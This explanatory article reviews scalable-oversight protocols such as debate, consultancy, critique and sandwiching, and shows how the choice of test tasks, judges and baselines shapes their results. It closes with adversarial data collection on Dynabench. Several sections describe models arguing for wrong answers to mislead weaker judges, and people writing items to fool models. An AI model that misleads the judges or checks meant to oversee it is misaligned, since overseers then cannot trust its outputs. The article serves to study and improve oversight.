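# Outside parties choosing evaluation tasks for oversight protocols

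## What is an oversight protocol, and who normally picks its test tasks?

An oversight protocol is a fixed procedure for having a weaker judge evaluate the output of a more capable system. The judge may be a person or a smaller AI model, and the output may be an answer, a summary or code. Researchers want such procedures mainly for training. A model learns from the marks its answers get, so a judge who marks wrong answers as right will teach it to produce wrong answers that look right. Research on this problem is called scalable oversight.

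Ordinary human marking works as long as people can recognise good work, even work they could not do themselves. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A person may have no idea how to control the joints but can still tell whether the flip happened. Marking can fail when an answer has a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list several reasons why a judge may be unable to reach the right answer alone, even though one exists. The judge may lack the knowledge (deciding whether an injury amounts to malpractice takes both medicine and law), the question may need more computation than a person can manage, or the judge's own biases may get in the way.

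### Debate, critique, consultancy and sandwiching

In debate, two capable systems argue for opposing answers before a judge. Under the original rules, both systems see the question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. One side's win is the other side's loss, so training rewards each debater for exposing the other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska, the other Bali, and Bali sounds warmer. The first replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh the passport problem without having thought of it first.

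The same paper gives a mathematical example of how far this could go in principle. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a huge number, and Bob disputes her count. Alice must then give separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range, and the judge checks that they add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of these counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. They keep halving the range until they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. For a range of about a trillion numbers, this takes about 40 halvings, and the judge does only a little addition and one primality test.

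Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. Let H be a judge who can run only quick checks, whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question q. If one system proposes an answer x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", the class known as NP. If an opponent replies with y, the form becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow with the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory. The theorem assumes perfect play, and they treat it as an analogy. With real judges, the proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Whether this holds in a particular setting is, they say, an empirical question, so someone has to choose which settings to test.

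Critique is a lighter procedure in which one model points out flaws in an answer and a human evaluator judges them. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries, and people with the model's help found about 50% more flaws than people without it. The method relies on a criticism being easier to check than the answer it is about.

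Consultancy is mostly used as a baseline for debate, the purpose for which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single expert argues to the judge for one randomly assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. They meant it to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to get high ratings. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns only to sound truthful.

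Sandwiching is an experiment that can be used to test any of these protocols. Non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do but less than experts do. The experts don't help them and only check the result at the end. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They used an existing answer key in place of the experts, and the non-experts just chatted with the model.

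Oversight protocols are meant for questions whose answers nobody can check independently, so experimenters can't use those questions to test whether the judge gets the right answer. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. The test task then stands in for the real one, and the choice of task matters a good deal.

### A standard experiment: debating a story the judge cannot read

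A common stand-in is QuALITY, a reading test created by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). They hired 22 freelance writers to read passages of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words and write multiple-choice questions about them. Annotators then tried each question. Some could read for as long as they liked, while others had the passage on screen for 40 seconds and five more seconds to choose an answer. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, it went into the hard subset, which holds about half of the 6,737 questions.

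Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, built a debate experiment on these questions. It runs like this:

1. The experimenters take a hard question about a science-fiction story and keep two of its four answers: the correct one, and the wrong one that earlier readers had rated the best distractor.
2. Two copies of a language model get the full story, and each gets one answer to defend.
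3. Over three rounds the debaters write arguments of up to 150 words and quote from the story. A program compares every quotation with the text and marks it as verified only if the words match.
4. The judge, who has not seen the story, reads the transcript and picks an answer.

The judge's accuracy is the share of correct picks. That number means little without a baseline, so Khan and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, where a single model gets 300 words per argument to keep the total length equal, and with a judge who sees only the question and the two answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. The quotation checker matters a great deal because, as the experimenters point out, the debater with the wrong answer could otherwise invent a different story.

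### How the authors' choices can favour the protocol

Khan and colleagues made nearly all the decisions in that description themselves, as experimenters in this field normally do. Most had a good reason, but several also made debate more likely to do well.

The largest choice is the domain, the kind of task the questions come from. Khan and colleagues had tried debate on other tasks and report the results in an appendix. With GPT-4 as both debaters and judge, debate did worse on nine of ten benchmarks than the best way of asking the model directly. GPT-4 debaters did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, either. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY to other researchers because the judge cannot see the story and has to rely on the debaters, and because a model defending a wrong answer seldom gives up there. This is sensible advice for people who want to improve a protocol, but anyone who follows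 it will be testing debate on a task where it has already worked. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that the judge's handicap in this set-up is artificial, since a superhuman system would also be ahead in reasoning and mathematics. They widened the test to nine tasks, which they picked themselves.

Some of the people who build the tests also run the debate experiments. *Safetywashing* (2024) names QuALITY and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as two datasets in common use for oversight experiments. Both come from New York University, where Michael and colleagues ran their debates. Samuel Bowman, an author of both datasets and of several of the debate studies, calls QuALITY the "primary testbed for debate so far" and GPQA a better benchmark for what comes next in his slides *Adversarial Scalable Oversight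 for Truthfulness*. Earlier debate experiments on QuALITY, by a team that included some of the dataset's makers, found no benefit, so the overlap should not be read as rigging. Michael and colleagues did find a benefit on questions from the same dataset. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they attributed the difference to longer debates, a judge who could ask questions, and a judge who could not read the story at all, which is again a decision about the task.

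Researchers then filter the individual questions. Khan and colleagues kept a question only if every untimed reader had answered it correctly and called it unambiguous. Some filter of this kind was necessary, because a faulty answer key marks correct judges wrong. Even after similar filtering, the debaters in the experiment by Michael and colleagues rated about 13% of the official answers as ambiguous or wrong. But filtering also removes disputed questions, which make up much of the work people want to oversee. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes the related point that current protocols assume a person can judge each subtask correctly, while experts will still disagree about some subtasks in hard research. A test built from undisputed questions can't show how a protocol performs when experts disagree.

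The selection was more direct for critique. Saunders and colleagues added four synthetic tasks to their summaries, including six-digit addition, where a criticism names one wrong digit. One of their two criteria for choosing these tasks was that criticisms should be easier to evaluate than answers, which is when critique ought to help.

Some choices, however, make the judge's task harder. Khan and colleagues used the most tempting wrong answer, partly to stop debaters from conceding, because concessions would have inflated the accuracy figures.

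The choice of judge matters too. Khan and colleagues started with 30 human judges and kept 21, selecting on agreement with other judges and on the quality of written explanations. They avoided selecting on correct answers, which would have leaked the ground truth into the protocol. The 19 people who debated and judged for Michael and colleagues included 12 undergraduates from the university debate team and six members of the research team. Bowman and colleagues left out two of their ten participants for being too good. Without help, one scored 84% on a test where the others averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on a test where the rest averaged 49%. Sandwiching needs non-experts, so the removal follows from the design, but the paper still describes it as a selection effect because excluding strong participants makes it harder to see cases where the model's help adds nothing.

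A protocol looks better when compared with a weak baseline, and consultancy may be one when a coin toss decides whether the consultant argues for the right or the wrong answer. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants with the wrong answer fooled the judges 40% of the time, and overall accuracy in consultancy was 74%. If right and wrong consultants were equally common, the judges must have been correct in about 88% of the cases where the consultant was right. If the consultant were instead right nine times in ten and the judges behaved as before, accuracy would be 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%, or about 85%, one point above the 84% that the same experiment found for debate. This is only a rough estimate, and Michael and colleagues used the even split to give both protocols the same starting odds. Still, Kenton and colleagues think the split probably makes consultancy a weak baseline,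 and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges do worse under consultancy than under debate when the consultant has the wrong answer half the time. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) dropped the coin toss and let the consultant defend the answer it had produced. They still chose the tasks themselves, surveying the available benchmarks and taking the hardest ones they could find with answers that a program can check.

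### What an outsider can take over

A task-setter is whoever picks the items or domains for a test. Giving that role to someone outside the team can mean several very different things.

The most limited way to involve outsiders is to let them write test questions within a fixed task. QuALITY's freelancers did this in a sense, though they didn't write their questions with a debate protocol in mind. A writer who did could target debate's known weaknesses. In the error analysis by Khan and colleagues, 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a correct answer that was difficult to demonstrate with quotations, so the writer could ask questions whose evidence is spread across the whole story. The task would still be reading comprehension with the story hidden from the judge.

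An outsider might choose a domain such as physics or code review, where there may be no text to quote. The protocol's designers would then have to find another kind of evidence that a judge can check.

Setting the pass mark is a separate power, and it can decide the outcome even when nobody disputes the data. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on all nine of their tasks, so debate passes if the mark is "better than consultancy". But they say strong evidence for debate would be a significant lead over a judge who answers alone and, where there is an article to read, accuracy at least equal to that of a judge who has read it. They report seeing neither. An outsider who writes every item but leaves the pass mark to the authors therefore leaves them a good deal of control over the verdict.

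Outsiders also differ in their aims. An independent task-setter wants a representative test, whose error rate estimates the error rate in use, while an adversarial task-setter looks for failures. If a protocol gives the wrong verdict on 2% of physics questions, an independent task-setter who draws 500 at random will see about ten errors. An adversarial one might study those ten, work out what they have in common, and write 500 new questions on which the protocol fails half the time. Both figures are correct, but only the 2% estimates how often the protocol fails in ordinary use.

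Pang and colleagues already used an adversarial incentive when they built QuALITY, but they targeted hurried readers. They paid writers a bonus for each question that most skimmers got wrong and careful readers got right. They took the idea from adversarial collection, in which people write items that a given system gets wrong. They didn't target a model because the models of the time scored so low on these passages that the writers would have learned very little from a model's failure.

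Language technology, the field that builds systems to translate, classify and answer questions about text, has well-developed ways of letting outsiders choose the test: adversarial collection, test sets written by specialists, and contests in which one team submits a system and another tries to break it. This practice is rare for oversight protocols. The experimenters chose the tasks in all the studies of debate, critique and sandwiching described here, including Elasky and colleagues' May 2026 study. Most of the evidence about how outside choice affects results therefore comes from systems with no judge or debaters, and applying it to oversight protocols requires an extra inference.

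## How much does the result depend on which tasks are picked?

Results from debate experiments have ranged from a 28-point gain over an unaided judge to accuracy below that of a coin toss. The models and debate rules account for part of this range, but the choice of task also accounts for much of it.

### Opposite findings on one reading test

Debate failed twice in 2022 on QuALITY, a reading test on which it later did well. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for assigned answers in at most 500 characters each, with up to three excerpts from the story. The judges were 194 online workers who had 90 seconds to look at the story. They had the story alone on some questions, the story and the excerpts on others, and the story, excerpts and arguments on the rest. The excerpts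 made the judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further, and they did best with the excerpts and no arguments.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to an earlier experiment in which writers had argued without seeing the other side's case. The 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per decision and could abstain. When the scoring did little to encourage abstaining, they got 74.8% of questions right without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% with the rebuttals as well. Chance could easily explain differences that small. The team concluded that debate was not a helpful format for reading comprehension, though it might still help on highly technical tasks.

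A year later Michael and colleagues found a clear gain on the same dataset, after changing several things at once. They hid the story from the judge, allowed longer debates, and limited each debater to 250 quoted characters per turn, so a round revealed at most about 1.8% of an average story. They also restricted the results to questions that earlier readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context, because a single quotation might settle the others. With human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time, 10 points more than in consultancy. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, that advantage disappeared, even though the dataset and rules were the same.

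The baselines differ as well. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with a baseline of people working from the story and some well-chosen excerpts, who were already right three times in four. Judges in the later experiment started with almost no idea which answer was right, giving each one a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates before reading any arguments. Debate had far more room to help there, so the 84% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 75%.

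Khan and colleagues kept the story hidden from the judges and used a stronger debater, GPT-4-Turbo, selecting the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. Debate helped model judges as much as it had helped human judges. The model judges scored 76% with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% unaided, while a model judge that could read the story scored about 92%. Debate therefore closed much of the gap between judging unaided and reading the story, on a task where the story contains the answer.

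Changing the individual questions made little difference to this result. Khan and colleagues ran seven smaller experiments with human judges before the main one, each on new questions. Accuracy in debates where the judge asked no questions stayed between 86% and 92%, even though they also changed prompts and models. All the questions had passed the same filter and concerned the same kind of story, so an outsider who supplied another batch like them would probably have found a similar result.

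An outsider who could change the difficulty would have had more influence. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judge accuracy with debate was 82.5% on easy questions and 65.7% on hard ones, about 9 points above ordinary consultancy in both cases. Debate had a smaller lead over double consultancy, in which the judge hears a separate consultant for each answer and the two never respond to each other. That lead was 0.3 points on easy questions and 3.7 on hard ones. Someone who tested only easy questions would conclude that letting the two sides reply to each other barely improves accuracy.

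### What happens when nothing is hidden from the judge

Kenton and colleagues checked whether the QuALITY result held on other tasks. They drew 128 questions from each of nine existing datasets and turned every question into a choice between the right answer and a random wrong one. Gemini Pro 1.5, a Google model, played both debaters. On three tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. On five others, covering mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, the judge and debaters had the same information. The remaining task used images, which the judge could also see.

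They used four models as judges and compared debate with the same judge answering alone. The results on the text tasks were:

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no clear difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

Kenton and colleagues think the two middle rows are the most informative, because Gemma was probably too weak to learn much from a debate and Gemini Pro 1.5 was overseeing its equal. In those two rows, debate clearly helps when the article is hidden and helps little or not at all when it isn't. The image task showed no clear difference between debate and answering alone.

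Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks, but that result depended on using a coin toss to decide which answer the consultant defended. Kenton and colleagues also looked only at cases where the consultant defended the answer it would have chosen itself, and compared them with debates in which one side did the same. In that comparison, consultancy led to more accurate judgements on the hidden-article tasks. The consultant's own choice was right 88% of the time on those tasks, so judges who trusted it did well. Judges in debates were still much better at noticing when the chosen answer was wrong, which may matter more for training than average accuracy.

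A second finding from the QuALITY experiments was also weaker on new tasks. Khan and colleagues found that judges become more accurate as debaters become more persuasive, which is encouraging if the plan is to train models to win debates. Kenton and colleagues found a smaller effect on the tasks with a hidden article and little difference between debaters on the others. They suggest the original trend may not generalize well beyond QuALITY.

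### Results from 2026

Most newer experiments no longer use hidden stories. Elasky and colleagues gave the judge the whole problem and a proposed solution. A critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and the judge then marked the solution correct or incorrect. They used 976 programming-contest problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Their measure, macro-F1, averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't score well by approving everything.

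On the puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14.0 and 15.7 points for the two pairs of models tested. On the programming problems, it beat consultancy by 14.0 points for one pair, or 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt, but made no real difference for two other pairs (+1.4 and −0.2). A team that tested only programming, with either of those two pairs, would have found no real benefit from debate.

Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objections for itself. Neither condition held in the pairs that gained nothing. One of those judges, gpt-oss-20B, did its own checking in 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy but only 31% under debate. If this explanation is right, whether a task is favourable depends on the critic and judge, so a task-setter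 who picks the domain but lets the authors pick the models controls only part of what determines the result. With only five pairs, they call the explanation a hypothesis. The puzzles were also much harder than the programming problems, which makes it difficult to separate the effect of the domain from that of the models' abilities.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of the choice of task changing the result. Jiang, Chen and colleagues had two strong models answer expert-level multiple-choice questions and kept only the 620 that exactly one model answered correctly. A weaker model then judged. They compared debate, double consultancy and their own protocol, disagreement resolution, in which the two models look for the point on which their disagreement depends and may change their positions.

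The questions came from three sources: the GPQA science questions; SuperGPQA, which spans 285 graduate disciplines; and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection meant to sit at the limit of what models can do. Averaging their results over two pairs of experts and two judges gives these accuracies:

| Questions | Double consultancy | Debate | Disagreement resolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA | 56% | 57% | 71% |
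| SuperGPQA | 59% | 52% | 66% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 55% | 38% | 49% |

On GPQA, debate is about as good as hearing the two experts separately, but on Humanity's Last Exam it is 17 points worse. The gap between the tests is even wider within one set of models. With the same two debaters and judge, debate scored 69.2% on GPQA and 32.6% on Humanity's Last Exam. Both are hard, multiple-choice academic tests, and an experimenter could defend using either.

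How Jiang and colleagues selected questions also affects how to interpret their results. They kept only questions on which exactly one of the two experts was right, so a judge who picked between the experts' answers by tossing a coin would score 50%. Judges averaged 49% with debate and about 20% when they answered alone, but most of this apparent gain comes from narrowing the options to two. The filter also removes every question that both experts got right, so none of these figures estimates how often a judge would be right in ordinary use. It is still a sensible filter for studying disagreements, which is what the new protocol is for.

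Two experiments with human judges used factual claims that many people initially get wrong. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no significant change. Accuracy started low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief that made the false statement more plausible. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate produced a smaller improvement on claims about COVID-19, from 63.2% to 70.1%, and that consultancy left people slightly less accurate than before.

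On the claims that Carro and colleagues wrote, model judges that were not told to hold a particular belief had mixed results with debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Both models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to learn from debate and could be persuaded to abandon correct answers.

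### Near-complete success on a suitable problem

Debate isn't the only approach whose results depend on where researchers test it. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the stronger one for a future system that knows more than they do. The measure of success is the share of the performance gap that the training recovers:

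(strong model's score − weak model's score) ÷ (strong model's best possible score − weak model's score)

If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model could reach 80% when trained on correct labels, the gap between them is 20 points. A strong model that reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered 0.75 of that gap.

Anthropic had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better training methods. The task was to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. The copies could run experiments, share findings and send their predictions to a server that returned a score. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and had recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. After five more days, the Claude agents had recovered 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

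Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, because the agents had a single objective score to improve. When it then tried the methods on other tasks, the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human-tuned baseline's result on coding. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. When Anthropic applied one of the agents' methods to Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement.

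The fuller account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, puts the production gain at half a point, within the noise. The comparison with the original experiment is also less direct than Anthropic's summary suggests. The summary says the production trial used the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues describe it as one of the top methods, and the one they name had recovered 0.78 of the gap in the original experiment. They tried only one way of extracting the strong model's preferences and suspect that this was the weak point. The trial therefore doesn't prove that the 0.97 method fails at scale, but it is a reason to doubt that success on one problem predicts success on another. Wen and colleagues also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on.

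Testing on several tasks during development seems to help improvements carry over to new tasks. In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in models, including deception and sycophancy. For each kind, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks at once. In all ten cases, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on a single benchmark instead, the improvement did not carry over.

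### Evidence that the chooser matters

Nearly all of these experiments vary the task, but the experimenters still choose it. To see how much the chooser matters, several people would have to design tests of the same claim independently. Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) did this in psychology. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, they gave 15 research teams the same five hypotheses about moral judgement, negotiation and unconscious attitudes. Each team designed its own study materials without seeing the others', and the organisers randomly assigned more than 15,000 participants to the different versions.

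For four of the five hypotheses, materials from different teams produced statistically significant effects in opposite directions, even though the participants came from the same pool. Even the most consistent hypothesis had effects ranging from −0.37 to +0.26 standard deviations. The teams' skill explained almost none of this variation, so hiring better designers wouldn't have removed it. Other scientists who looked at the materials could predict better than chance which versions would show larger effects.

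The psychology result may not carry over to oversight protocols, because questionnaires about moral judgement may be more sensitive to wording than multiple-choice science questions with fixed answers. The 15 teams also had no method of their own to promote, so their results show how much findings can vary when everyone is trying to run a fair test, but not what happens when the designer wants a particular answer.

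*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) compared how well methods for cleaning up data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA did in the papers that introduced them and in later papers by others. The methods did better in the papers that introduced them. Favourable choice of datasets is one possible reason, but authors also know their own method best, can fix its bugs more easily, may compare it with weak rivals, and may report only the variant that worked. The study can't show how much each of these contributes. Having an outsider pick the data would address only the choice of datasets.

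Readers may need to discount results for new oversight protocols in the same way. Jiang and colleagues introduced disagreement resolution and found that it beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of dataset and models they tried, but they also chose the datasets and the question filter.

### An illustration: the best and worst of five domains

Suppose, for illustration, that a protocol's true effects on judge accuracy across all possible test domains are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. The protocol would improve accuracy in some domains and reduce it in others.

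On a bell curve, the largest of five random values lies on average 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five domains picked at random will therefore show an effect of about 1.163 × 5 = +5.8 points, and the worst about −5.8. A single domain picked at random shows zero on average.

Authors who try the protocol on all five tasks and publish the best result will therefore report a gain of about 5.8 points, even though the protocol has no overall effect. Letting an adversary choose the task only reverses this bias, because an adversary who tries the same five and publishes the worst result will report an equally misleading loss.

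The choice of tasks can raise a result even when authors run only one experiment, because they usually have some idea in advance of where their method will work, as the forecasters in the psychology experiment did. If their guesses have a correlation of 0.5 with the true effects, and they test only the domain they think most promising of the five, the expected result is about +2.9 points, half what they would get by testing all five and reporting only the best. An adversary with equally good guesses who picked the least promising domain would get about −2.9.

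Measurement noise makes the problem worse. If each domain's test uses 128 questions with debate and another 128 without, and accuracy is around 70%, chance alone gives the measured difference a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Adding the real differences between domains raises the standard deviation to 7.6 points, so the best of five domains would show a gain of about 8.8 points. Only around 3.8 of those points would be a real effect in the chosen domain, and the rest would disappear on a second test with new questions. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own work, where the agents' reported score is the best of roughly 150.

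The 5-point standard deviation is an assumption, and the real one could be larger. In Jiang and colleagues' results, debate's advantage over double consultancy ranged from −17 to +1 points across just three question sets.

Choosing domains at random removes the bias, but a single domain still gives an imprecise estimate. In the illustration, it would typically miss the true average of zero by about 4 points. Averaging over five random domains lowers the standard deviation of the estimate from 5 points to 2.2. Random selection requires a list of domains, and whoever writes the list can bring back the bias by leaving out domains where the protocol is likely to fail.

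## How does adversarial test collection in the style of Dynabench work?

In adversarial collection, organisers choose a task, and people outside their team write questions for it one at a time. The writers try each question on the system and see immediately whether it fails. The organisers keep the failures as a test set, improve the system and start again. This method doesn't need a list of domains. The best-documented examples come from language technology, not oversight.

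### One item, from writing to retraining

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used the method on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each round went like this:

1. A paid online worker gets a short passage and a target label, such as "contradicts". The worker writes a statement that fits the label but that the model might get wrong.
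2. The model labels the statement at once, and the writer sees the probability it gave each label.
3. If the model was right, the writer tries again with the same passage, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If it was wrong, the writer explains what probably misled it.
4. Two other people check the label of each statement that fooled the model, and a third breaks ties. The researchers discard the item if the checkers still disagree with the writer.
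5. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed failures as a test set. They add most of the other items to the training data, including those the model got right, and train a stronger model for the next round.

According to one passage, melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, unlike ranged weapons. The writer had to contradict the passage and wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model classified this as following from the passage. One checker agreed with the writer and another thought the passage left the matter open, so a third decided in the writer's favour.

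Without the checkers, a writer could appear to fool the model by mislabeling an example. If the writer labels a true statement "contradicts", the model will disagree and the screen will show a success.

### The verified error rate

The usual measure of how well a model stands up to the writers is the verified error rate:

items the model got wrong and checkers confirmed ÷ all items submitted

Nie and colleagues also recorded the unverified rate, which counts every item on which the model disagreed with the writer. They attacked BERT and RoBERTa, which were among the best language models of the time.

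| Round | Model attacked | Unverified error rate | Verified error rate | Average tries per passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, several copies | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, several copies, with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 |

In the second and third rounds, the software randomly picked one of several separately trained copies of the model for each attempt, so writers couldn't rely on the quirks of a single copy. The verified rate rose slightly in round 3 because the passages changed. The first two rounds used only Wikipedia, while the third added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to guides. On Wikipedia passages alone, the rate fell again, to 6.9%.

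The gap between the two error rates consists of apparent failures that the checkers didn't confirm, so their labels are doubtful. These made up 11.4% of all items in round 1, 8.5% in round 2 and 8.9% in round 3. Confirmed failures fell by more than half over the same period, and by the later rounds about half of the apparent failures were unconfirmed. The problem would be worse with a more reliable system. If a system really failed on only 2% of items and another 9% were apparent failures with doubtful labels, fewer than one in five apparent failures would be real.

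The checking worked fairly well. A linguist who reviewed 500 confirmed items from each round found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable.

Retraining helped much more with old failures than with new ones. The type of model that writers attacked in round 2 got 19% of that round's test items right, well below the 33% expected from guessing. After training on round 2's data, it got 44% right. Writers then attacked this improved model in round 3, and it got only 20% of the new test items right. The writers had also changed their approach, and the share of sampled failures involving numbers or dates fell from 38% in round 1 to less than half that by round 3.

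A verified error rate also depends on the writers. As Nie and colleagues note, it is a valid way to compare two models only if the writers are equally good and the passages equally hard, and it doesn't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary text.

### How much of a failure belongs to one model

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to reading comprehension. The writer read a passage, asked a question about it and highlighted the answer. A program then compared the model's answer with the highlighted words, allowing for small differences such as "New York" and "New York City". Writers beat BiDAF, the oldest of the three models, on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%. These rates are from before any checking, so they aren't comparable with the verified rates for inference. The whole project produced 36,000 questions and cost about $27,000.

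To test whether the failures would last, Bartolo and colleagues then trained each model ten more times on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had, by design, got none of the collected questions exactly right. The new copies got between 11% and 20% exactly right, so some of the failures were accidents of a single training run. RoBERTa, a better model, got 48% exactly right on a fresh set of questions that BiDAF had failed, after training on other questions of that kind.

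Bartolo and colleagues kept a question in the test set only if at least one of three other non-experts gave the same answer as the writer. About 88% of the questions written against BiDAF passed, and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers acknowledge that this rule can throw out valid questions. In a test of oversight, it would remove many of the questions that oversight protocols are meant for, because non-experts can't answer those questions alone.

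### Dynabench and who defined its tasks

Facebook AI released Dynabench, a public website based on the method, in 2020, according to its *Dynaboard* (2021). The site began with four tasks: inference, reading comprehension, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues report in *Dynabench* (2021) that verified error rates ranged from 33% for inference to 44% for hate speech, but warn that differences in models and interfaces make the tasks hard to compare.

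Readers need to know which items a rate covers. The published 33% for inference may describe only the newest round. Kiela and colleagues list 170,294 inference items, but more than 99% of them come from the three rounds by Nie and colleagues, where the overall verified rate was 9.5%. Even if every remaining item had been a failure, the rate for the full set would be about 10%.

Outsiders had limited freedom on these tasks. In the inference rounds, they wrote the statement but didn't choose the passage or the label. Writers on the hate-speech task could enter any text they liked, but the organisers had decided what the model should detect. Less freedom sometimes gave better material. On the sentiment task, people who edited a sentence from a real review produced more varied language than people who started from scratch.

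Dynatask let outsiders define the task itself. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reports that adding a new task had previously taken months of programming with the Dynabench team. With the new tool, an outsider sent in a short proposal and, once an administrator approved it, wrote a short file describing the inputs, outputs and scoring. The software then built the pages for writing and checking items. When the paper was published, the site had 24 tasks, and 5,595 workers had contributed about 559,000 items.

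Task owners also had considerable control over the result. They supplied the texts and could supply the models, chose how to decide whether an answer was correct, set the level of agreement needed among checkers, and could rewrite the instructions at any time. They also had to find and pay the writers. If the designers of an oversight protocol owned the task, outside writers would control only the items. An independent owner could also choose the domain and define what counts as a failure.

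### What happened to the platform

Dynabench later moved to MLCommons, an industry and academic consortium best known for its tests of computer speed. By March 2023, Dynabench was hosting leaderboards for contests about training data, according to Google's *Data-centric ML benchmarking* (2023). *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in training language models on small amounts of text that also used Dynabench to receive and rank entries. MLCommons then combined Dynabench with the data contests in one working group. The group's undated page, *Data-centric ML*, still presents adversarial collection as part of the group's purpose, but the group also aims to find sustainable funding and work out how to manage Dynabench as a product.

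People were still using the software in late 2025, to label existing text rather than to fool a model. Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026), in *CommonLID*, modified it so that more than 80 volunteers could mark which language a piece of web text was written in. They finished collecting labels for 109 languages in November 2025.

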